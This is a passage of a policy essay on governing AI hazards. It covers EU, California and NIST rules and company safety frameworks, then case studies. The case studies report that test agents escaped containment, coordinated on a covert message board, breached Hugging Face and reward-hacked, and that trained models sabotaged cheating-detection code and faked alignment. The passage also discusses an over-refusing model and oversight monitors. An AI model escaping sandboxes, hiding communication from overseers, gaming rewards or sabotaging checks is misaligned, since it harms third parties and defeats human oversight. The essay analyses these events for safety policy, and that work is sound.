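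The Commission first used these powers in late August, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor their models after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

In the autumn, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a further round of questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment in response. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg,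 that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

These questions bear on risk identification, but they mostly concern hazards that incidents have already revealed. A harder test of the Act would be a case where the Commission thinks a company searched too narrowly for risks, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

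### Does the Act cover testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a strong legal defence. As Apollo Research notes, Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The reason, according to an introductory passage reproduced by Future of Life Institute, is that the law should support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

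Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays this argument and an unnamed Commission official's reply. The official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The Hugging Face breach affected customers in the EU.

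The official's reading suits the purpose of the exemption, since a company hacked by an agent has not agreed to take part in research. But it fits the wording less well, because the exemption depends on whether the developer has released the model or put it into service. Scannell calls it a stretch to say that an agent enters service by escaping. Courts may have to settle the question.

Despite the exemption, a company must still assess a model's risks if it sells the model in Europe. The duties apply once the model is on the market, and a company can hardly meet them without earlier tests. But because of the exemption, the duties may not cover harm that a model causes during those tests, which is how several of the 2026 incidents happened. Companies that sign the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. However, the fines come from the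 Act, so breaking that promise may have no legal consequence if the Act does not apply.

It is also unclear when the exemption ends. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a model internally, for example by giving it to staff in Europe. On that view, a developer whose engineers use an unreleased model for ordinary work might already have duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exemption as covering research, development and prototyping before release on the market, so internal use appears to be exempt.

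### California and NIST

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI.

| | EU Act and Code | California's SB 53 | NIST's framework |
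|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | The Act is binding and the Code is voluntary | Binding | Voluntary |
| Hazards to identify | Four named risks and any other systemic risks | Catastrophic risks of a few defined kinds | Whatever the system's context suggests |
| Duty to search beyond the list | Yes, under the Code | No general duty | None, though the guidance encourages a broad search |
| What companies must publish | Summaries, in some cases | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments | Nothing |
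| Largest penalty | 3% of annual turnover | $1 million per violation | None |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its cause as well as its scale, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a criminal closely directs the model's attack on the hospital, the risk may fall outside this definition however many patients die, because a human is overseeing the model. The EU's definition of cyber offence includes help for malicious people, so it covers such an attack if the attack is large and sophisticated enough.

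California's approach is stronger on publication because anyone can read a company's framework and compare it with what the company does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to check their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. It is still unclear how detailed a framework must be, which gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague.

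The EU's penalties can also be much larger than California's. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Identification falls mainly under "map", in which an organisation records what a system is for, where people will use it, whom it could affect, and which components come from other companies. The organisation then works out the likely benefits and harms, and by that point should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

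This would work well for a hospital that wants to buy a note-taking tool, since it knows its own patients, staff and computers. But the developer of the underlying model has no single context to map. The guidance may still influence large developers, because SB 53 requires them to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks.

### What three companies promise

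SB 53 leaves much of the frameworks' content to the companies, so the table describes what three leading developers wrote in their 2025 frameworks. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6.2 in late 2026 still covered biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
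| Other hazards under study | Cyberattacks | Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication and undermining safeguards, among others | Reasoning that could help a model escape human control |
| How a new hazard is added | The company investigates other capabilities and can set thresholds for them | The hazard has to meet five criteria | The company may update the framework if it thinks this necessary |
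| Who decides whether to proceed | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Corporate governance bodies |

OpenAI's criteria are the clearest of the three. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (adding to what was already possible), and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes sense for setting a threshold, but it can keep hazards that nobody understands well enough to measure off the main list. OpenAI partly addresses this by studying further hazards separately.

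Cohere, a smaller developer, went further and excluded autonomy and self-replication. It argued that research on these risks was too immature and often lacked clear accounts of how harm would occur. The EU's Code, by contrast, invokes the precautionary principle for systemic risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from scientific data, so a lack of evidence is not in itself a reason to leave a risk out.

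### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 8% (Cohere) | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Risk identification | 7% (Cohere, Microsoft and Naver) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
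| Risk modelling | 4% | – | 41% (Meta) |
| Open-ended search for unknown risks | 0% | – | 10% |

Google DeepMind scored 20% overall and 22% for risk identification. It was the only company to cover all four areas that SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. Most companies monitored two to four areas of risk, and few explained why they left others out.

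All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% for open-ended red-teaming. Amazon and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the 12 committed to a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed. No company scored above 10% for feeding red-teaming results back into its risk models.

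SaferAI scored only what the frameworks promise, so a company with a low score may still look for hazards. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but SaferAI could not tell from the paper whether the company still did it. A high score can also be misleading, because a company may break its promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a public report on the model, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

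The percentages also depend on SaferAI's judgement about what a good framework contains, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. But companies could score higher without inventing new practices. One that adopted the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54% overall and 47% for risk identification, the latter almost three times the median.

### A fixed list or an open search?

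A fixed list of risks creates duties that a regulator can check. For example, the AI Office can check whether a developer assessed the risk of cyberattacks by looking for a scenario, test results and a decision. A list also helps companies with few safety experts, which might otherwise miss a well-known hazard.

The disadvantage is that companies may put nearly all their effort into the listed hazards. SaferAI's results are consistent with this, since companies had plans for a few familiar risks and almost none for unfamiliar ones. But the results do not show that the EU's list caused the pattern, because some frameworks are older than the Code. Companies and regulators may have drawn on the same expert opinion, and the familiar risks may really be the worst.

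An open duty is better suited to new hazards but much harder to enforce. To show that a company had broken it, the Commission would have to argue that a competent search would have found a particular risk. This is hard to prove before an accident, and after one it is too easy to believe that the risk was obvious. The Act's category of "systemic risk" makes enforcement harder still. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the term is less a concrete threshold for intervention than a stand-in for uncertainty about these models.

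The Commission also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Uuk reports that several civil society groups complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

It is easier to check whether a company searched for risks than whether it found them all. Companies that sign the Code must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show these records to the AI Office on request. The office could ask which risks a company considered, which ones it rejected and why, and how much time testers spent without a fixed target. If the company had considered only the four named risks, the office would have good reason to doubt that it had looked for others, although this check would not reveal a hazard that everyone had missed.

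Regulators can also add to what companies must consider. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but a developer may release many models in that time. The AI Office can act faster, because companies that sign the Code must consider relevant information from the office or its panel of independent scientists when they list risks. The office could tell every company about a hazard that one of them had discovered.

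This would work only if somebody at the office looks for new hazards. In July 2025, the same experts warned that the staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow developments in frontier AI, and recommended creating a dedicated team to do so. The office has since begun some of this work. In November 2026, it presented a review of recent developments to an advisory body, covering AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

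## Does early understanding decide which safeguards work?

If early understanding decides which safeguards work, developers who understand a hazard early should end up with better safeguards than those who understand it late. This is plausible because each safeguard has to interrupt a path to harm, but it still needs checking against what has happened. Two events at AI companies in 2026 and three sets of experiments provide some evidence. The people involved understood the hazards to different degrees, from noticing a signal to working out how a hazard led to harm.

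### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release. Agents running on these models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment and solve a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Instead, some of them got onto the internet, broke into Hugging Face and looked for the answers there. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

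The trouble had begun at least two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a message for other agents on a shared internal service | – |
| About 26 May | Some used the service as a message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this, but the behaviour continued |
| 27 June | Some scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the scan to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
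| 4–6 July | They overloaded the shared service, which they had already taken over | Staff took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about and brought up a new copy |
| 7–8 July | They reached the internet again by another route | The company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | They broke further into OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Staff stopped the test, connected it to the Hugging Face breach and told Hugging Face |

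On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, the responders knew that the agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. But they did not have a good understanding of why the agents were doing this or what they might do next. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of the message board. They treated the problem as a set of software flaws and had them fixed, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. This is the best evidence in the case that early understanding decides which safeguards work, because the fixes addressed the agents' last route but not their reasons for looking for one.

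The on-call staff might have prevented the breach by stopping the test on 27 June, but only if somebody had used the pause to find out what was driving the agents, or had kept the tests switched off. OpenAI did interrupt its hacking tests in early July, and the breach still followed.

OpenAI found much of the explanation afterwards. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and its creators had said that some might be impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

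Training had made this worse. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a reward for a correct answer. Researchers call this "reward hacking", which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings for such openings during a training run that contributed to the prototype.

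This explanation suggests safeguards such as removing impossible tasks and no longer rewarding agents for cheating, which differ from the ones OpenAI applied in early July. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who investigated the incident, made a similar argument in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Cotra called relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents will soon be more capable and will keep looking for holes if their motives stay the same. The agents had kept coordinating after they found the answers, and had tried to manipulate the system that would score them.

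OpenAI's staff were running the test because they knew the models might be good at hacking, but they had not recognised the models' propensity to use that capability against the test itself. A review before public release would not have helped either, since the prototype was never going to be released. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it for the same reason.

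#### Safeguards that OpenAI had switched off

The breach is also evidence against the claim, because some general safeguards, which nobody had designed with a secret message board in mind, might have prevented it. OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full hacking ability. After the breach, it repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also tried having a second AI model review risky actions before an agent takes them, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

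OpenAI ran these experiments itself, on an incident it had already studied closely, so the safeguards may work less well on unfamiliar incidents. Telling agents to stay within bounds could also make them look less capable than they are, which would partly defeat the purpose of the test. But the company could have avoided this by using the reviewing model only to alert staff, without telling the agents or blocking anything.

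A lack of understanding was not the only problem. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed senior executives months before the breach to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, and the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces internal complaints about the company's security back to before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The two employees could recommend better monitoring without predicting what the agents would do, and their managers could have followed the advice without knowing more than they already did.

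### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decisions about Claude Mythos Preview are a more encouraging case. People had identified AI-assisted hacking as a hazard long before the model existed, and tests showed how good it was at hacking before the public could use it. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which let them use the model to secure their own software. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

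Restricting access was a general safeguard. To use it, Anthropic needed to know that the model was unusually good at hacking, but not who might misuse it or against whom. The same measure would have worked for a model unusually good at designing weapons.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, which put it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws.

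The most useful safeguard depends on whether a model finds new flaws or mainly exploits known ones. If it mainly exploits known flaws, hospitals and companies need to install fixes faster. If it also finds flaws nobody knew about, giving defenders the model first helps them find and fix those flaws before criminals find them. Project Glasswing might help in both situations, since defenders who know which flaws are exploitable can fix those first. But its value depends partly on an ability that Epoch AI considered uncertain.

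Epoch AI estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in April, so the trend would reach the same level around November. The restriction could therefore give defenders some months to prepare, but it could not keep this level of skill away from the public for long.

Mythos Preview's lead was already smaller on at least one test. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes ExploitGym results published in May, in which Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model reached 15. If a competitor's model can solve about three quarters as many tasks, restricting one company's model may remove only a small part of the risk, depending on who can use the competitor's model and how well its safeguards work.

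Nobody knows how many attacks the restriction prevented, because nobody can observe what criminals would have done with open access. If there was no wave of attacks in those two months, the restriction may have worked, or criminals may not have been ready to use the model.

The release of Fable 5 required more detailed knowledge, because Anthropic had to decide which requests to pass to the weaker model. Anthropic seems to have chosen cautiously, since Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity. Some of the people who ask such questions are defenders. A developer that better understood which kinds of help matter most to an attacker could refuse fewer requests and reduce risk by the same amount. In this case, understanding may do more to prevent unnecessary refusals than to make the safeguard work at all.

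### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

The filtering experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, come closest to testing timing directly. Models trained on filtered data resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of dangerous text, over ten times more than models with the best safeguards added after training.

A developer can use this safeguard cheaply only if it identifies the hazard before training. If it recognised the hazard afterwards, it would have to retrain the model from scratch, which would cost at least a hundred times as much as the filter. The delay is even worse for an open-weight model, because people may have downloaded the unfiltered version and the developer cannot recall it.

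However, a list of key terms was enough to build the filter, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for naming a hazard early than for building a full risk model. Even with the filter, the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied with a question. The tests also measured knowledge about biology, so they do not show how much harder the filter would make it for a real person to build a weapon.

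Identifying a hazard early does not guarantee that any such filter exists. Mythos Preview's hacking skill, for example, was a by-product of more general training. Anthropic could perhaps have removed articles about famous cyberattacks, but a model that understands software well can probably work out many attacks on its own. Filtering out the hacking skill might also have removed much of the coding skill that customers pay for.

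### When cheating leads to worse behaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). "Misalignment" here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, such as deceiving them.

The team gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. It then trained the model on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used before and knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to, such as pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

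They then compared several remedies.

| Remedy | What it acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, based on conversations | How the model answers people | The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent |
| Safety training in more varied situations | How the model behaves in many settings | Effective |
| Preventing the cheating | The source of the problem | Effective |
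| Telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable | The link between cheating and other bad behaviour | The model cheated over 99% of the time, but misalignment fell by 75–90% |

A developer that knew only that its model was misbehaving would probably choose ordinary safety training. The training would seem to work because the model would pass tests based on conversations, but the model would still be dangerous as an agent.

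The last remedy in the table, which researchers call "inoculation prompting", makes little sense without a theory of what is going wrong. According to the researchers, a model learns from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too, so when training rewards it for cheating, it also takes on some of those other traits. Inoculation prompting tells the model in its instructions that cheating is allowed. Cheating then no longer implies bad character, much as bluffing in a card game does not make somebody a liar. Of the five cases, this one most strongly supports the idea that knowing the mechanism leads to a better safeguard. It also supports acting early, since the developer has to change the instructions while the model is still in training.

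But two other remedies also worked, and a developer could have used them without this theory. It could prevent the cheating because it wants honest test results, and vary its safety training because varied training is generally a good idea. Prevention is difficult because the developer has to find every way to cheat. OpenAI reports that it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still get past its fixes. Inoculation is therefore most useful against cheating that a developer fails to notice.

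Inoculation alone would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. The inoculated model still cheated nearly all the time, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat. A safeguard that prevents one way reward hacking leads to harm may not prevent another.

The study appeared about six months before OpenAI's agents started leaving messages for each other. It gave readers reason to treat cheating during training as a warning of something worse. Some of the relevant understanding therefore existed in the field, but it evidently did not lead anyone to stop the test on 27 June. The researchers had also deliberately taught the model how to cheat and chosen tasks where cheating would work, so it was reasonable in 2025 to wonder how often the same thing would happen by accident.

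### When agents copy each other's cheating

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the predictions and methods in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

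Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid found that the obvious safeguard, letting the other agents see the cheat rejected, gave little protection. The cheating also carried over to new tasks.

The failed safeguard rested on a sensible theory, that agents copy a cheat because they see it succeed. If that were the main reason, rejecting the cheat should have stopped most of the copying. The result suggests that seeing the cheat is often enough to prompt copying, perhaps because it shows an agent an option it would not otherwise have considered. Better grading, which OpenAI has introduced since the breach, would still help to avoid rewarding cheats during training, but it might do much less to stop cheating from spreading among agents already working together.

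If agents cheat because they have seen others do it, developers could reduce cheating by limiting what agents see of each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A very rough calculation shows how limiting contact might help. If each cheating agent exposed three others that had not yet seen a cheat, it would produce about 1.3 new cheaters on average (3 × 0.44), and cheating would keep spreading. If it exposed only two, it would produce about 0.9, and each outbreak would tend to die out. This assumes that the 44% rate stays the same at every step, which it may not, but it suggests that modest limits on contact could make a large difference.

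Limiting contact between agents has drawbacks, because developers often want agents to share their work. It may also be hard to enforce. After OpenAI removed the access its agents had used for their message board, the agents built another board on the same service within days.

Vaid published these findings in November, four months after the breach. That was too late to affect the incident, but the findings could still help a company that is about to rely on rejecting cheats. They fit OpenAI's account, which lists messages from other agents as one cause of its models' misbehavior.

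### How much the cases can support

Only some of the safeguards in these cases required people to know how the hazard worked.

| Safeguard | What people needed to know | What researchers could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the known flaws at OpenAI | How the agents had got out | Nothing |
| Restricting Mythos Preview | That the model was very good at hacking | Nothing |
| Filtering the training data | Which knowledge was dangerous | Unfiltered models, with and without later safeguards |
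| Inoculation prompting | Why cheating led to other misbehaviour | Models trained without the special instruction |
| Rejecting a teammate's cheat | That agents copy cheats | Agents that saw the cheat accepted |

The two real events have no comparison group, so we can't know how July 2026 would have gone with a better-informed team at OpenAI, or April 2026 with Mythos Preview open to everyone. The three sets of experiments have comparison groups, but none gave some developers an explanation early and others the same explanation late. O'Brien and colleagues changed the type of safeguard along with its timing, so filtering's advantage may come partly from being a better method rather than from being applied sooner. The Anthropic team compared remedies it had designed itself, with the same knowledge of the problem throughout.

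#### Hindsight

OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. This is fair, but the warnings were much easier to recognise once people knew about the breach. On-call staff may see many alerts that turn out to be harmless.

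Suppose a company gets 200 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and one of them comes before a break-in. Staff who always let the test continue will be right 199 times out of 200. This makes the decision on 27 June look less careless, but it does not make always continuing a good policy. If a pause would prevent the break-in, pausing after every alert is worthwhile whenever a break-in costs more than 200 times as much as a pause. At $20,000 a pause, that threshold is $4 million.

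OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. Its monitoring system now reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, and alerts staff to signs of serious misbehaviour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to understand what the agents are doing first, because uncertainty is now a reason to stop rather than carry on. OpenAI believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it designed the system after learning what had happened.

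The company has also extended its monitoring to all internal uses where models have tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This is close to what the two employees had asked for.

#### Selection

These five cases are unusually well documented. When a company understands a hazard early and deals with it quietly, there is often no incident and so no public account. Leaving out these successes makes early understanding look less useful than it is. But researchers are more likely to publish a remedy that worked than one that failed, which makes early understanding look more useful than it is. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

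Even in the best-known case, the evidence is weaker for May and June, when early understanding would have been most useful. The outside investigators concentrated on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, according to Axios, and for the earlier weeks the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account. Other companies also seem to have lacked this understanding, since Anthropic and Meta both disclosed after the breach that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

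Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. A company that studies hazards carefully probably has more safety staff, more money and more patience with delays, all of which would improve its safeguards anyway. Even if careful companies had fewer incidents, their early understanding might not be the reason.

#### Safeguards that needed little knowledge

General safeguards worked well in several of these cases. ChatGPT's ordinary instructions sharply reduced break-ins in OpenAI's later experiments, and varied safety training worked in the Anthropic study. Developers have also added safeguards against hazards they had identified but not confirmed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra protection because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

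The cases therefore give little support to the idea that safeguards fail unless somebody first understands the hazard in depth. They better support the narrower claim that knowing the mechanism mattered most when the obvious safeguard missed the cause, as with OpenAI's fixes in July, ordinary safety training and the rejection of cheats. Each of these measures seemed reasonable, and people needed either a better explanation or a good test to see that it did not address the problem. Timing mattered most when a safeguard had to be added before or during training.

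### What a proper test would look like

Researchers could test the claim by experiment, using models with planted hazards like those in the auditing games described earlier. They would give many teams the same budget and the same type of model, and ask each team to make its model safe. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of knowledge, they would assign the teams at random to five groups:

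- teams that learn the name of the hazard before training;
- teams that learn the name only after training;
- teams that learn the name and the mechanism before training;
- teams that learn both only after training;
- teams that learn nothing and have to rely on general safeguards.

Separate testers who do not know which group a model came from would then try to make it cause harm. They would also measure how useful it remained, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. The planted hazards should include dangerous knowledge, bad tendencies and behaviour that spreads between agents, since a method that works on one may not work on another.

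The experiment would have to be large. If general safeguards stopped 50% of the planted hazards and well-informed teams stopped 70%, researchers would need about 90 trials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five groups would require about 450 trials. That is too many for human experts, but it might be possible if the trials used small models and AI agents served as the teams. The results might not apply to frontier models or to hazards that researchers did not plant.

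A cheaper experiment could examine the decision of 27 June directly. Researchers would collect real alerts from several companies, including many that turned out to be harmless, and ask experienced staff who did not know the outcomes whether to stop each test. Half of the staff would also get a short explanation of how agents had started to cooperate and cheat. If this half stopped more dangerous tests without stopping many more harmless ones, the explanation would have improved their judgement. If they stopped more of both, a rule requiring a pause after every unexplained alert would work as well.

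Developers could also check whether they have found the right cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour stems from specific training runs, and whether a developer's planned measures would reliably address the root causes. In OpenAI's case, researchers could train one copy of a model on the original tasks and another on tasks without the loopholes and the impossible problems, then give both the same test in a much more secure environment. If the second copy still tried to get out, the explanation would be incomplete, and safeguards based on it might fail.

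METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the shared service. A company that wanted this kind of evidence would have to pause its tests for much longer than that.

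## How can hazards be governed before they are understood?

Properly investigating a single incident can take months, and the laboratory trial that gave novices AI models from mid-2025 was not published until February 2026. Companies keep releasing models in the meantime, so they and governments must either act on incomplete evidence or wait for more.

Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

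The problem is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. Planners in 1900 could have shaped towns to need fewer cars, but they had little idea what traffic would be like. By the time people knew, millions lived in suburbs that depended on cars.

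Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem of governing hazards before they are understood. By this standard, a model that runs only on its developer's computers is a safer choice than one whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can still withdraw it.

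AI models change so quickly that a government that waits for solid evidence may end up with evidence about models that few people still use.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

*Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI policy should rest on credible evidence, and that governments should think carefully about what counts as credible. A rule based on a mistaken theory of harm costs money and may displace a better rule. The paper also calls on governments to help produce evidence faster rather than simply wait for it, for example by requiring companies to disclose more and protecting independent researchers who test models in good faith.

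In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that calls for more research can be used to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did in the 1980s. A high standard of proof also favors action on harms that have happened before or that show up quickly in statistics, because these are easier to document than harms that are new or spread slowly. The companies that a rule would restrict also own much of the evidence about AI.

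They argue that the first rules should produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, reporting incidents, having outsiders assess risk and protecting whistleblowers. California's SB 53 is based on similar reasoning. Events in 2026 support their point about who holds the evidence, since much of what the public knows about agents breaking into other systems comes from companies' searches of their own records.

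The two groups therefore agree on more than their titles suggest, and both would probably support a duty to report incidents. They differ more over restrictions, such as a ban on releasing some kinds of model. People who worry most about bad rules will want strong evidence before imposing a restriction, whereas those who worry most about delay will ask why the public should bear the risk while a company decides what to disclose.

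In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its cause. They would put many defences outside the model. For example, a model asked to write a marketing email cannot detect whether the email will be used in a scam, but an email filter can examine the message, the sender and the links.

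Resilience requires much less knowledge of AI than prevention does. In the earlier hospital example, offline backups reduced the expected harm from ransomware by 75%, and they would also help after a fire. Narayanan and Kapoor add that limiting powerful models to a few companies creates other dangers, because a failure or abuse at one company would affect everyone.

But their argument is stronger for hazards whose damage can be reversed, such as the loss of hospital records, than for those that kill people, such as epidemics. It also relies on AI changing society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer of 2026. Hospitals and armies may still adopt models more slowly than the models improve,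 but criminals can misuse a model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

Prevention and resilience can also support each other. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes using the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to repair software and strengthen infrastructure. On this view, even a restriction that lasts only a few months is worthwhile if defenders use the time well. Anthropic's June framework (2026) similarly combines duties for developers with public investment in defenses against biological and cyber attacks.

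### Precaution and the risks it creates

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting before the evidence is complete. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments adopted a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage that could be serious or irreversible. A group of scientists and activists issued a stronger version in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

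The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator that blocks a new medicine until someone proves it safe protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease it treats. Taken literally, the principle would forbid both approving the medicine and blocking it. Sunstein thinks it seems to provide clear guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

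The filters on Claude Fable 5 block criminals, but also some of the people who defend hospitals. Slower AI development might also delay cures, a risk that Amodei takes seriously even though he wants to slow down. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Sunstein's objection is much weaker against the mild version, which requires only cost-effective measures and therefore already involves comparing costs. He also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Even this narrower rule gives no clear answer if people think that both developing a technology and forgoing it could be catastrophic. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Few people may share that view,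 but the precautionary principle alone cannot refute it.

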